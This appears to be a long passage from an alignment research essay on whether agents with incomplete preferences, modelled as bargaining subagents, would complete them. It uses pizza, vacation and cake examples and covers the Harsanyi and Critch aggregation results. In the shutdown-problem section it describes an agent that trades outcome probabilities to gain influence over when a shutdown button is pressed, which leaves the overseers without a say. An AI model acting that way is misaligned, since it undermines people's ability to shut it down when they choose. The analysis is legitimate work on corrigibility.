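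Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent like this can't end up with a trio, because a better contract would then have been available. They don't work out which completion it would arrive at. Their argument assumes that the subagents can sign any contract they like and that the space of possibilities is compact, which rules out an endless series of better and better contracts with no best one. They say the remaining problem is one of bargaining, and that the agent will miss out on an improvement only if the bargaining fails.

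Given suitable offers, a better contract provably exists, but the subagents will sign it only if they can find it, divide the gain and hold each other to their promises. In the dialogue, Soares is talking about "smart folk who value resources", and he readily agrees with Wentworth that the pancreas and the thalamus are not going to start making side trades in cellular fuel. If an agent's parts can't negotiate, they can't make the improvement that the stability argument describes.

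### Pizzas that are worth holding for what comes next

Wentworth and Lorell present *Why Not Subagents?* as an intuitive sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous. Most of their doubts arise because what an agent holds now can affect what it gets later.

The problem appears if we add one more trade to the one-offer case, in which a vegetarian always turns up at the end and will swap a sausage pizza, but only for a mushroom one. With both vetoes, John and David now end up with sausage or anchovy, each half the time, for expected utilities of 2.5 and 3.5. Under the randomized contract, they have a mushroom pizza to swap only three times in eight, and their expected utilities are 2.375 and 3.25. The contract used to benefit both of them but now hurts them both, because it still turns mushroom into pepperoni even though mushroom is now more useful.

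The original set-up avoids this because its offers don't depend on which pizza the pair are holding. The chance of sausage was 37/64 in every version of the three-offer case. For other offers, Wentworth and Lorell propose replacing each pizza's utility with its instrumental value, the expected utility of what holding it will lead to. With the vegetarian on the way, mushroom is worth 4 to both John and David, more than either anchovy or pepperoni. The only missing preference is between those two, so there is no trio and no reason for a contract. They expect that shifting towards options every subagent values more in this sense will generally be an improvement once later effects are counted, but they don't prove it.

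Instrumental values also change over time. The mushroom pizza loses value as the time left to find a vegetarian runs out, or if John and David hear that there are fewer vegetarians around than they thought. A ranking that they fixed when they signed would soon be out of date. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that subagents should commit to a policy, which can respond to the time and to new information, instead of a fixed set of preferences. (If John and David expected different offers in the first place, there might be no odds that suited them both.)

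A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's *A shutdown problem proposal* (2024) suggests that subagents that haven't had time to consider every possible deal might adopt a policy of following the first acceptable one until they find something better. In that case, the preferences they complete could later be renegotiated, while the policy for revising deals would stay in place.

Wentworth and Lorell also turn to instrumental values to deal with the subagents' inconsistent myopia. In the current model, John never accepts a worse pizza to enable a later swap, yet he signs a contract meant to improve later outcomes. If the subagents used instrumental values throughout, they would think ahead at both stages.

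It is then less clear why they need the contract, since an agent that plans its trades and isn't tied to the veto rule can reach A+ without one. The one-offer pizza case is harder to plan around because there are no later offers to consider. If John is holding a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, he can see exactly how things will turn out, and he would still rather keep the mushroom.

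## Whether every subagent would agree to the change

An agent with incomplete preferences has to judge any change to itself by the preferences it has now. Under unanimity, it prefers the change only if at least one subagent expects to be better off and none expects to be worse off. Suppose the vacationer could become someone who ranks the beach above skiing. That would settle every choice between vouchers, but the subagent that ranks the beach last would get its least favourite vacation more often. The vacationer therefore doesn't prefer the change, no matter how many money pumps it would protect them from.

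Petersen presses this objection in an exchange with Wentworth about *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Wentworth suggests that if an agent's subagents would trade with each other, the agent would precommit to act as though they had, but he adds that the mathematics still needs working out. Petersen asks for an example, which would have to show that the agent strictly prefers the commitment to what it would otherwise have done, not just that its subagents could negotiate one.

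An agent has no preference about a change if some of its subagents expect to gain from it and others expect to lose. So an agent with incomplete preferences may not prefer to complete them. If it starts maximizing a weighted sum of its subagents' utilities, it will do at least as well on that sum as before, but one subagent's utility can fall even as the sum rises.

### Every fixed ranking has a loser

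In the one-offer pizza case, every completion without ties makes at least one subagent worse off than keeping both vetoes would. John and David both already rank sausage first, cheese last and pepperoni above mushroom, so these completions differ only in where they rank anchovy.

| Place of anchovy | John | David | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above pepperoni | −0.5 | +1 | John |
| Between pepperoni and mushroom | −0.25 | +0.875 | John |
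| Below mushroom | +0.25 | −0.125 | David |

The obvious contract is for John and David both to drop their vetoes, but John would refuse it because it ranks anchovy in the middle. David, in turn, would refuse the ranking that suits John best.

The randomized contract survives the objection because it mixes two of these rankings. With probability 1/4, John's promise binds and anchovy ranks in the middle. With probability 3/4, the pair act as though anchovy ranked below mushroom. John loses under the first ranking and David loses under the second, but each has an expected gain of 1/8, so both can accept the gamble.

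This makes the random draw essential. Without it, the table lists every alternative to keeping both vetoes, and for each one, either John or David would refuse.

With different offers, John and David might not need the gamble. When they get three random offers, they both gain by dropping their vetoes. So unanimity rules out only the fixed completions that make one subagent worse off to benefit another, and which ones do that depends on the offers the agent expects.

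### When there is nothing to sign

A contract can help only if the agent would otherwise waste something. A vacationer who plans ahead won't keep the ski voucher (A) when two swaps would get them skiing plus a dollar (A+). Suppose they flip a coin to decide whether to stop at the beach (B) or go on to A+. Always going on to A+ would be better for the subagent that ranks the beach last and worse for the one that ranks it first, and always stopping at B would do the opposite. Since the vacationer never ends up with A, there is no A to replace with A+, and no other change would benefit both subagents. The vacationer can therefore leave their preferences incomplete without losing anything.

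Thornley relies on planning of this kind. If we can train agents to make a plan and stick to it, money pumps give them no reason to complete their preferences in advance. Writing as EJT, Thornley proposed a policy that achieves less, which is never to choose anything worse than an option one has turned down. A contract would add nothing to this policy in the worsening pump. But a veto agent that keeps A at the first node hasn't yet turned anything down, so it can follow the policy and still miss A+.

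Trades that the agent can't reverse cause a different problem. Suppose the second offer might never come, and the vacationer can't exchange the beach voucher for the original ski voucher. If the subagents sign, the one that ranks the beach last gains a dollar's worth if the offer comes, but is stuck with the beach if it doesn't. Whether it should sign depends on how much it dislikes the beach. If it considers the beach one dollar worse than skiing, it should sign if the second offer is more likely than not. If it considers the beach $100 worse, the offer has to be more than 99% likely.

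Randomizing doesn't help with this. If the subagent allows the first swap only half the time, it halves both the possible gain and the possible loss. The randomized pizza contract makes up for the extra anchovy by turning some anchovy pizzas into pepperoni, which is possible because John and David sometimes start with anchovy. The vacationer always starts with skiing, so there is no existing chance of the beach to reduce.

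Even John and David can both gain from a contract only if they might later be able to trade anchovy for pepperoni. Let r be the probability that someone offers them pepperoni when they hold anchovy. If David's promise always binds and John's binds with probability p, they both gain when p is between r/2 and 2r. With r at 1/4, as before, that range runs from 1/8 to 1/2. With r at 1/100, it runs from 1/200 to 1/50, and the contract that keeps anchovy as frequent as before is worth only 1/200 of a unit to each of them. With r at zero, no contract benefits them both. So if trades are hard to reverse, even a small effort to negotiate could outweigh the gain.

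When acceptable contracts exist, the subagents may still fail to agree on one. If John holds out for the lowest acceptable p and David for the highest, they will keep their vetoes and both lose out. People often hold out because they don't know how much the other side stands to gain. This may be less of a problem for a single agent that can inspect all its subagents than for a company or committee.

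Larger committees don't have to settle every disagreement separately. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with independent prospects*, describe a group whose members form a connected network. If each linked pair has complete preferences, so does the whole group. This result assumes that the group respects any preference its separate subgroups share, and that each member cares about something to which everyone else is indifferent.

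The result makes sense if we think of a pair with complete preferences as having settled how much one member counts against the other. If John counts twice as much as David, and David counts three times as much as a third member, then John counts six times as much as the third member, even if those two never negotiate. A committee of ten can therefore settle all forty-five of its pairs with nine agreements. But if it has only those nine and one fails, the committee splits into two groups, and nothing determines how much the members of one group count against those of the other.

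A single agent without parts has a version of the bargaining problem too. It prefers every contract strictly inside John and David's range to no contract, but it has no preference between a contract near the low end and one near the high end. So its preferences give it a reason to sign a contract but don't determine which one. If it follows the veto rule, it will sign the first acceptable contract it considers. It will then refuse to change p, because any change would make either John or David worse off. Two agents with the same incomplete preferences could therefore bind themselves to different odds if they considered the contracts in different orders.

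### After the draw

John and David both like the randomized contract before the draw, but one of them will regret it afterwards. If John's promise binds, his expected utility is 1.25, less than the 1.5 he would have had if they had kept the vetoes. If it doesn't bind, David's expected utility is 1.875, less than the 2 he would have had with the vetoes.

Whether the contract holds depends on how it binds the subagents. If the loser still has his veto and has only promised not to use it, he can break the promise as soon as keeping it makes him worse off. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) borrows the idea of individual rationality from game theory, which concerns whether anyone in an ongoing deal would ever prefer to defect. Under the pizza contract, no subagent would prefer to defect before the draw, but the loser would afterward.

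The same paper cites Schelling (1985) on how people enforce rules on themselves. People can't always commit to plans they agree are good for them, so they often turn to someone else to hold them to those plans. John and David might likewise need a third party that lets the swap go through even if the loser objects.

Alternatively, the contract could remove the veto, so that the pair would need a new decision to restore it. If that decision also has to be unanimous, the contract is safe, because whoever gained from it will refuse. When John's promise binds, David is 0.875 better off than under the old vetoes. When it doesn't bind, John is 0.25 better off. The loser can't get a third arrangement accepted either, because by then any arrangement that helped him would hurt the winner.

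Requiring unanimity can even preserve a contract that neither John nor David would have signed if they had known more. Suppose they learn of the vegetarian's offer of sausage for mushroom only after the draw, and the offer makes the contract a bad deal for both of them. If the draw bound them both, they will agree to repeal the contract. But three times in four, only David is bound. John then expects 2.75 with the contract and 2.5 without it, so he blocks the repeal, even though David would gain from it.

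They could avoid this by agreeing on a policy that covers vegetarians, but they would have to think of vegetarians before the draw.

An agent that rewrites its preferences doesn't need anyone to enforce the result. Once it ranks anchovy between pepperoni and mushroom, it judges everything by that ranking. The losing subagent's objection disappears because the preferences behind it are gone. The agent has no reason to bring back the old vetoes, since that would mean turning down pizzas it now prefers.

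### Whether one agent can bargain with itself

Promises and vetoes make most sense if there is more than one party, and a single agent may have nobody to bargain with. Petersen points out that building a group out of several agents is different from building a single agent with incomplete preferences, and that the theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* don't rely on subagents.

But Wentworth's *What's hard about the shutdown problem* describes the contract without any parties. Its example is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent prefers outcome A2 to outcome A1, and nobody presses the button in either. It has no preference between either of them and B, where somebody presses the button. Like John and David, the agent could precommit to turning some A1 outcomes into B and some B outcomes into A2, with odds that leave B as likely as before.

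For example, a commenter imagines that the agent starts with a 40% chance of A1, a 10% chance of A2 and a 50% chance of B, and ends up with a 10% chance of A1, a 40% chance of A2 and the same chance of B. The overall chance that someone presses the button doesn't change, but the agent now has more influence over when that happens. Another commenter points out that this is bad for the people who wanted to decide for themselves when to press it. They aren't party to the deal, so they can't veto it.

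The agent can see that the deal is an improvement without checking any subagent's preferences. The randomized pizza contract, for example, only replaces a 1/8 chance of mushroom with a 1/8 chance of pepperoni. The pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so by the independence axiom they prefer the contract.

This argument would also work for one person with the same incomplete preferences. It therefore meets Petersen's demand, but only for an agent that would otherwise follow the veto rule.

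Petersen considers a different agent, which plans ahead and avoids any plan that is worse than another available one. According to Petersen's theorems, no other course of action would predictably leave this agent better off by its own preferences, so it can't strictly prefer any commitment to what it already does. If it could randomize in John and David's position, it wouldn't have kept both vetoes in the first place.

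A commenter on Petersen's article replies that the planning agent can't do better because it already makes the trades a committee would make. The commenter argues that one agent can notice that its preferences break down into several completions, and trade these off against each other to gain resources without harming any of them. Petersen answers that subagents that had negotiated would each get an agreed share of the choices, whereas a planning agent that lacks a preference between X and Y can always pick X, always pick Y, or switch back and forth.

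The commenter is right that an agent can trade its completions against each other without having parts, since the argument from independence makes no reference to parts. But this doesn't give the planning agent a reason to change. Once it has ruled out keeping the plain ski voucher, it can still choose either the beach or skiing with the extra dollar. A contract that settled this choice in advance wouldn't give it anything it prefers.

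### Completing preferences for no reason

An agent with no reason to complete its preferences may still complete them. Suppose the vacationer who flips a coin between B and A+ gets the chance to become a committed skier. One subagent would gain and the other would lose, so the vacationer has no preference about the change. If Thornley's behavioural definition of a missing preference applies to this kind of choice, the vacationer will sometimes make the change.

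A commenter on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* worries that Thornley's proposal seems to allow agents to keep the gaps in their preferences, but not to forbid them from making trades that fill those gaps.

Small chances of changing add up if the change is permanent. If an agent has probability h of completing its preferences on each occasion, the chance that it still has gaps in its preferences after n occasions is (1 − h)ⁿ. At 1% per occasion, half of a large group of agents would have complete preferences after 69 occasions, and about 5% would still have gaps after 300. At 0.1% per occasion, reaching 5% would take about 3,000 occasions. These rates are illustrative, but most agents could end up with complete preferences in this way without gaining anything from them.

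The change might well be permanent. A completed agent has a utility function, and it would prefer not to regain gaps in its preferences, because it might then choose things that this function ranks lower. Accidents might still restore some agents' gaps. If each agent with gaps loses them with probability h per occasion, and each completed agent regains them with probability k, the share of agents with gaps eventually settles at k/(h + k). With h at 1% and k at 0.1%, that share is about 9%.

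The calculation also assumes that the agent makes a new decision on every occasion. A veto agent doesn't drift, because whichever subagent would lose by the change blocks it each time. An agent that makes a plan at the start and sticks to it decides only once. If each such agent has a 99% chance of planning to keep its gaps, about 99% of them will still have gaps after 300 occasions.

A small cost of changing may not be enough to stop the drift if the agent's subagents judge gambles by their expected value. Suppose every subagent values a dollar equally. The agent will then prefer to stay as it is only if the change costs at least as much as the largest gain any subagent expects from it. For the coin-flipping vacationer, becoming a committed skier would have to cost at least a dollar, because the subagent that ranks the beach last expects to gain that much from the change. If that subagent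 thought the beach was $100 worse than skiing, the change would have to cost at least $50.50.

A cost can also turn a contract that the agent prefers into one that it merely permits. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown would use up resources. In the button example, this could make B slightly worse, even though the agent would have a better chance of A2. If one subagent cares only about how well things go in B, it will veto the deal, however much the agent stands to gain elsewhere. The agent then has no preference about the deal, so it might still take it. (If the cost made every outcome worse, the agent would prefer to refuse.)

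The commenter doubts that a gap would stop many agents from taking such a deal. Suppose someone with no preference between A and B faces an even chance of each, and can add a billion dollars to A by giving up one dollar in B. The commenter is virtually certain that a human would accept. The vacationer's two subagents would accept too, if both value money at the beach as well as on the slopes. Losing the dollar blocks the deal only if the agent has a subagent that doesn't care about the billion.

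Thornley expects competent agents to be less willing to accept costs than a committee would be. Imagine that an ice cream shop is giving you a free ice cream and will spin a wheel to choose the flavour. The seller offers, for a dollar, to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice. Thornley argues that if you have no preference between any of the flavours, you will reliably refuse, even if you would only have to pay when one particular flavour came up.

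Thornley defends this by arguing that a willingness to pay would be hard to reconcile with your other choices. Suppose that on Mondays you can either pick a flavour or spin the wheel, while on Tuesdays you have to spin but can bribe the seller. Spinning on Monday would be strange if you like some flavours more than others, and paying the bribe on Tuesday would be strange if you don't. The general principle is that an agent with no preference between options prefers not to pay to shift probability between them, provided that every option stays possible, at least one gets worse and none gets better.

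An agent that followed this principle wouldn't pay even a cent to raise its chance of skiing from 50% to 99%, so a small cost would stop it from drifting in this way. But a committee whose members judge gambles by their expected value can't always follow the principle. The subagent that ranks the beach last would pay a cent for such a large increase in the chance of skiing. The committee would therefore have no preference about a deal that Thornley's agent reliably refuses.

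Thornley's agent would also have to give up some of its strict preferences to become an expected utility maximizer. If the vacationer came to rank A+ either above or below the beach, they would pay a small enough amount to make the better one more likely. If they ranked the two equally, they would have to rank the beach above A, and would pay to make the beach more likely than A. The principle requires them to refuse all these payments. For an agent like this, becoming a maximizer isn't a completion, because a completion keeps every strict preference the agent already had.

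An agent might also have to keep spending resources after it has changed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites an argument by Bales (2023) that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can be demanding and bring only limited benefits. It also cites a result by Camara (2022) that for a large class of utility functions, agents can't tractably compute the choices that the axioms of rationality require, so they have to approximate them. A utility function might therefore take a lot of resources to use, even if it took few to adopt. If each decision cost a cent, a hundred decisions would use up the dollar that the vacationer's subagent gains from becoming a committed skier. To save resources, some completed agents might also stop comparing options that are hard to rank, which would bring back some of the gaps in their preferences.

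## What kind of agent an agreement produces

If the subagents agree on a contract and keep it, Wentworth and Lorell expect them to form an agent with a single utility function. If they share beliefs and can use lotteries, any plan that can't be improved for one subagent without making another worse off does maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. But the weights can depend on which offers the subagents receive. If their beliefs differ, the weights also change as the agent learns more.

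### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes

The best-known argument for adding utilities together is the aggregation theorem of Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives its three conditions:

1. Each member of a group ranks lotteries as an expected utility maximizer would.
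2. The group as a whole does so too.
3. If every member ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the group. If some member also ranks it higher, the group ranks it higher.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' functions.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example to explain why. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one coin flip, both get the fruit they want on heads and a coconut on tails. In another, Ann gets her apple and Bob a coconut on heads, while Bob gets his strawberry and Ann a coconut on tails. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither cares which coin flip they get. The group can't care either. If its utility for two coconuts is zero, its utility for pleasing both must equal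 its utility for pleasing only Ann plus its utility for pleasing only Bob.

This argument works only if the group already has a utility function. The second condition includes completeness, so the theorem can't give a committee with preference gaps a reason to fill them. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop completeness and find that the preferences of a group that respects unanimity are represented by a set of weighted sums of its members' utilities, possibly more than one. A committee that follows only unanimity uses every possible weighting at once. If it completes its preferences and still respects unanimity, it settles on one weighting.

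The result still holds approximately when a group with a single utility function violates unanimity slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the group's function then differs from a weighted sum of its members' utility functions by at most half the size of the violation allowed.

### Why a plan that wastes nothing has weights

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives a weighted sum of utilities without assuming that the group has a ranking. Two players are building a machine to act for them both and must choose its policy, which settles what it will do after anything it might observe. Critch proves that if no other policy would be better for both players, the chosen policy maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities.

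We can see why on a graph where each policy is a point, with one player's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If the machine can choose between two policies at random, it can also reach every point on the straight line between them. The reachable points therefore form a region with no dents in its edge. We can draw a straight line through any point on the upper right edge, where neither player can gain unless the other loses, so that the whole region lies on one side of the line. The slope of that line gives the weights, and no other reachable point has a higher weighted sum.

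Without lotteries, the region can be non-convex. For example, someone deciding how to spend the evening might have one subagent that loves football and one that loves opera.

| | Opera | Football | Staying home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football subagent | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Opera subagent | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Staying home is a maximal option because the subagents don't unanimously prefer either outing to it. But no weighting of the subagents ranks it first. If the football subagent has weight w and the opera subagent has weight 1 − w, football scores 3w, opera scores 3(1 − w) and staying home scores 1, so one of the outings always scores at least 1.5. The cantaloupe cake is in the same position, since no weighting of taste against health ranks it first.

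A coin flip between the two outings gives each subagent an expected utility of 1.5, so both prefer it to staying home. More generally, if no weighting of the subagents' utilities ranks an option first, some lottery over the other options is better for every subagent.

Lederman's objection applies to this coin flip too, since one subagent gets 0 instead of 1 whichever way the coin lands. If we give up the independence axiom for that reason, the person can reasonably stay home, and no weighted sum describes that choice.

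If every subagent has a positive weight, the converse of Critch's result also holds, so any plan that maximizes the weighted sum is undominated. If a subagent's weight is zero, a plan might maximize the sum even though another plan would be better for that subagent and no worse for the others.

The randomized pizza contract also maximizes a weighted sum. In the one-offer case, the sum is twice John's utility plus David's, which gives mushroom and anchovy 5 each and pepperoni 8. The contract therefore produces an agent that prefers pepperoni and is indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, with the random draw breaking the tie.

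The weights don't determine how to break the tie, so an agent with these weights would be just as happy with odds at which John or David would have refused to sign. Critch lists this as a limitation of the result. Weights may pick out a straight stretch of the region's edge, and the players then need another way to choose a point that leaves each better off than no deal. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves and each set of weights picks out one point.

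### Different offers, different weights

When John and David get three random offers, the contract that keeps anchovy as frequent as before now gives David twice as much weight as John. Mushroom then scores 4, and anchovy and pepperoni both score 7. John and David have the same preferences as before, but because the offers have changed, the agreement produces an agent with a different utility function.

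Changing weights between problems can be wasteful. Suppose John and David can give John 1 unit of utility or David 3 units on Monday, and John 3 units or David 1 unit on Tuesday. If they favour John on Monday and David on Tuesday, they get 1 unit each, when the opposite choices would have given them 3 each. Neither wasteful choice looks like a mistake on its own, because the alternative would have been worse for one of them. But no single weight on John supports both choices, because favouring him on Monday takes a weight of at least 3/4 and favouring David on Tuesday takes a weight of at most 1/4.

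John and David can avoid the waste by fixing their weights in advance or by making one plan for both days. Critch's result covers whole policies, so if they have the same beliefs, one pair of weights will fit everything in an undominated plan. But if they later negotiate again over a problem that the plan didn't cover, the result doesn't require the new weights to match the old ones.

Amartya Sen raised a related objection to Harsanyi's theorem, as Mongin (1994) reports. The theorem gives weights for one set of utility functions, but Sen wanted weights that would stay the same if the functions changed. Mongin responds with a version of the theorem that covers many sets of functions at once.

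We also need to fix the scale of each utility function before we can compare weights. If we doubled all of John's numbers and halved his weight, the agent would behave as before. "Twice as much as David" has meaning only relative to the utilities that Wentworth and Lorell assigned.

### Bargains that break the independence axiom

Some bargaining rules don't rank lotteries by a weighted sum. John Nash's bargaining solution, for instance, selects the lottery with the highest product of gains, where each party's gain is its expected utility minus what it would get without a deal. Suppose the football and opera subagents would each get 0 without a deal. Then football and opera each have a product of 0, while the coin flip has 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

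An agent that ranks football and opera equally but prefers a coin flip between them violates the independence axiom. An expected utility maximizer with that ranking would be indifferent among all three. A rule that maximizes the expected utility of whichever subagent does worse also violates the axiom, since it assigns 0 to each outing and 1.5 to the coin flip.

A group might well want to rank lotteries this way, because the coin gives everyone a fair chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Peter Diamond (1967) among those who reject Harsanyi's argument by denying independence. Greaves notes that some people accept the axioms of expected utility for an individual but not for a ranking of what is better overall.

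In any single problem, Nash's rule still selects an undominated lottery, so some set of weights fits its choice. Each subagent's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. In the original case, the football and opera subagents each gain 1.5, so their weights are equal. Suppose the football match is replaced by a cup final that the football subagent values at 6. Nash's rule still recommends a fair coin, which gives the football subagent 3 and the opera subagent 1.5, so the opera subagent's weight must be twice the football subagent's. With equal weights, the person would have gone to the final without flipping a coin.

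An agent that ranks lotteries by Nash's product also has trouble accepting the result of a coin flip. If the coin lands on opera, the product is back to 0, and if there is still time to get to the match, a new flip would raise it to 2.25. The agent would pay a little for the new flip, and then for another one after that. It has to stick to the first result to avoid this. An expected utility maximizer with equal weights doesn't have this problem, because it never preferred the coin flip to the opera.

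### When the subagents disagree about the facts

So far, the subagents have disagreed only about what they want. But committee members often have different beliefs too, and a single agent may be undecided about how likely something is as well as how good it would be. We can represent this by giving each subagent its own probabilities.

Suppose one subagent thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and another thinks it is 0.2. Each values being in control of the agent at 1 and not being in control at 0. If they flip a coin for control, each expects a value of 0.5. If they instead bet control on the weather, so that the first gets control if it rains and the second gets control if it doesn't, each expects 0.8, so both prefer the bet to the coin flip.

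An agent with fixed, unequal weights wouldn't carry out this bet, because it would give control to the same subagent whatever the weather. With equal weights, it would be indifferent about which subagent had control, so it could use the weather to break the tie.

Critch closes this loophole with an example about cake. Alice and Bob have a robot that will look at a cake and then either split it or give all of it to one of them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from splitting it.

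No fixed weights produce this policy. The robot would give the cake to Alice if her weight were above 2/3, give it to Bob if her weight were below 1/3, and split it if her weight were in between. It would be indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice at 2/3, or all to Bob at 1/3, but no weight would make giving it all to Alice and giving it all to Bob tie for best.

Critch's main theorem gives the rule that replaces fixed weights. An undominated policy evaluates each player's prospects using that player's own beliefs, and gives each player a weight proportional to

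initial weight × probability that the player assigned to what the machine has observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and she gets all of it. If they had each been only 60% confident, her weight would have risen to 0.6 and the robot would have split the cake. The split makes sense because the bet would then have been worth only 18 to each of them. If they had the same beliefs, their weights would never change, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

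The shifts can become very large. If the two subagents that disagree about rain think each day's weather is independent of the last, then after five rainy days the one that expected rain will count 1,024 times as much as the other. The agreement eventually produces an agent that serves almost only the better forecaster, even though predicting rain well doesn't make anyone's goals better.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and put it in a grid world with two goals. The agent acted for two parties, its principals. The first wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ground was icy, so that each move failed with probability 0.2. When moves did always succeed, the agent set off towards goal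 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success had multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1.25, raising it about sixfold in total. When the ground was icy, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered a slip impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point, by simulating 100 runs in the world that principal believed in. The expectations of the principal who believed in ice were high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The other principal expected little after the first slip. They warn that losing parties may be tempted to stop cooperating, as the loser of the pizza lottery is.

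We can still describe the agent as maximizing one fixed function. Critch shows that its policy would be optimal for someone who is unsure which of two worlds they live in. In one, Alice's beliefs are true and only her utility matters, and in the other, the same is true of Bob. The agent's shifting weights are then its changing opinion about which world it is in. But this description assumes a link between facts and values that neither Alice nor Bob believes in.

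It isn't clear that the subagents should want such a bet. The two that disagree about rain each expect 0.8 units of control, or 1.6 in total, but they have only one unit to share. The cake bet looks even worse, because it gives Alice and Bob a total of 30 whatever the true chance of a red cake, while splitting the cake gives them 40. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

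Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. On that view, a group needn't respect a unanimous preference that rests on conflicting beliefs. An internally divided agent could try to settle its beliefs before its subagents bargain. Critch assumes that the players have already settled what they can and still disagree, even though they know each other's beliefs.

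Economists have proved several versions of a more general conflict. According to Danan and colleagues, Harsanyi's way of combining preferences is impossible unless all the individuals have the same subjective probabilities. Critch avoids the conflict by respecting unanimity about whole plans and giving up a single set of beliefs for the group.

### Groups that act like one investor

Economists also study this question in groups that share investments. Robert Wilson (1968) defined a syndicate as a group that makes a common decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff. He asked when its undominated choices match those of a single expected utility maximizer with one set of probabilities.

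This can happen even if the members have different beliefs. Suppose two partners each value money at its logarithm, so every doubling of their money is worth the same to them. One thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 and the other thinks it is 0.2. If they have equal weights, the best contract gives the partner who expects rain 80% of the proceeds if it rains and 20% if it doesn't. The contract already includes their bet on the weather, so the partnership can judge investments as though it were one logarithmic investor who thought the probability of rain was 0.5.

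But suppose the partner who expects dry weather values money at its square root instead, which makes them more willing to take risks. The best contract now gives them a larger share of large payoffs than of small ones. The partnership then treats rain as about 80% likely when the stakes are very small and about 20% likely when they are very large, so no single probability fits all its choices.

Wilson concluded that a group whose members have different beliefs acts like one investor if and only if, in each state of the world, every member's payoff is a linear function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*. Linear contracts are enough, but they are necessary only if every smaller group within the group also acts like one investor. For example, the two logarithmic partners could take on a third, who values money at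 its square root and thinks the probability of rain is 0.5. The original pair already act like an investor with that belief, so all three can act like one investor even though their contract isn't linear.

Investors can settle their bets in money because they have a payoff to divide. The vacationer's subagents have only one vacation between them, so they would have to settle a bet by changing how much each counts in later choices.

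Even when its members share beliefs, a group may have a different kind of utility function from theirs. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2020) find that a representative agent exists only under strong restrictions on the members' utility functions, including on how those functions depend on a person's discount factor. Suppose one member values each year half as much as the year before, and another values it 90% as much. If the group weights them equally, it values next year 70% as much as this year, but the year after that about 76% as much as next year. The group therefore doesn't discount at a constant rate, although both members do.

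If the group sticks to its original plan, the patient member's influence grows over time, just as a better forecaster's would. The patient member counts about 357 times as much as the impatient one in decisions about the tenth year. The impatient member had little reason to object at the start, because it then valued the tenth year at about a thousandth of the present one.

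## Avoiding losses by planning instead of changing preferences

The vacationer's subagents need a contract because each vetoes swaps one at a time. An agent that remembers what it has turned down, or compares whole series of swaps before it starts, may be able to avoid the same losses without changing its preferences. Thornley and Petersen have both proposed rules for doing this.

### Remembering what was turned down

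Thornley, writing as EJT, proposed that an agent should never choose an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. In the worsening pump, a vacationer who swaps the ski voucher (A) for the beach (B) has turned down A. They prefer A to the ski vacation that is a dollar worse (A−), so the policy rules out swapping B for A−, and they keep B. If they had faced the choice between B and A− without first turning down A, they could have taken either.

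It might seem that a policy like this would sometimes make the agent act against its preferences, by forbidding one option and leaving only options it likes less. But this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive:

1. Suppose the policy forbids Y, because the agent has turned down X and prefers X to Y.
2. Suppose the agent prefers Y to another option, Z.
3. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z, so the policy forbids Z too.

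The policy therefore never permits anything worse than what it forbids, but it could still forbid everything on the menu. To rule that out, EJT assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent wouldn't give up A to reach a menu on which everything was worse than A. But suppose the beach hotel closes just after the vacationer has swapped, and the seller offers a choice between A− and a ski vacation that is two dollars worse. The policy forbids both. EJT would blame this on the vacationer's lack of information, not on their preferences.

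### Comparing whole sequences of trades

The policy takes only past choices into account, so it doesn't help someone who keeps A and misses out on A+, the ski vacation with an extra dollar. Thornley's Caprice Rule, a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, also takes future choices into account. Under this rule, an agent never makes one sequence of trades if another available sequence would lead to something that at least one subagent ranks higher and none ranks lower. The agent chooses arbitrarily or at random among the remaining sequences.

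| Sequence | If the second offer is A− | If the second offer is A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | A (allowed) | A (forbidden) |
| Make only the first swap | B (allowed) | B (allowed) |
| Make both swaps | A− (forbidden) | A+ (allowed) |

The vacationer who flipped a coin at every node had a 94% chance of losing a dollar at least once in ten rounds of the worsening pump. If they instead flip a coin once per round to choose between the two allowed sequences, they never lose a dollar.

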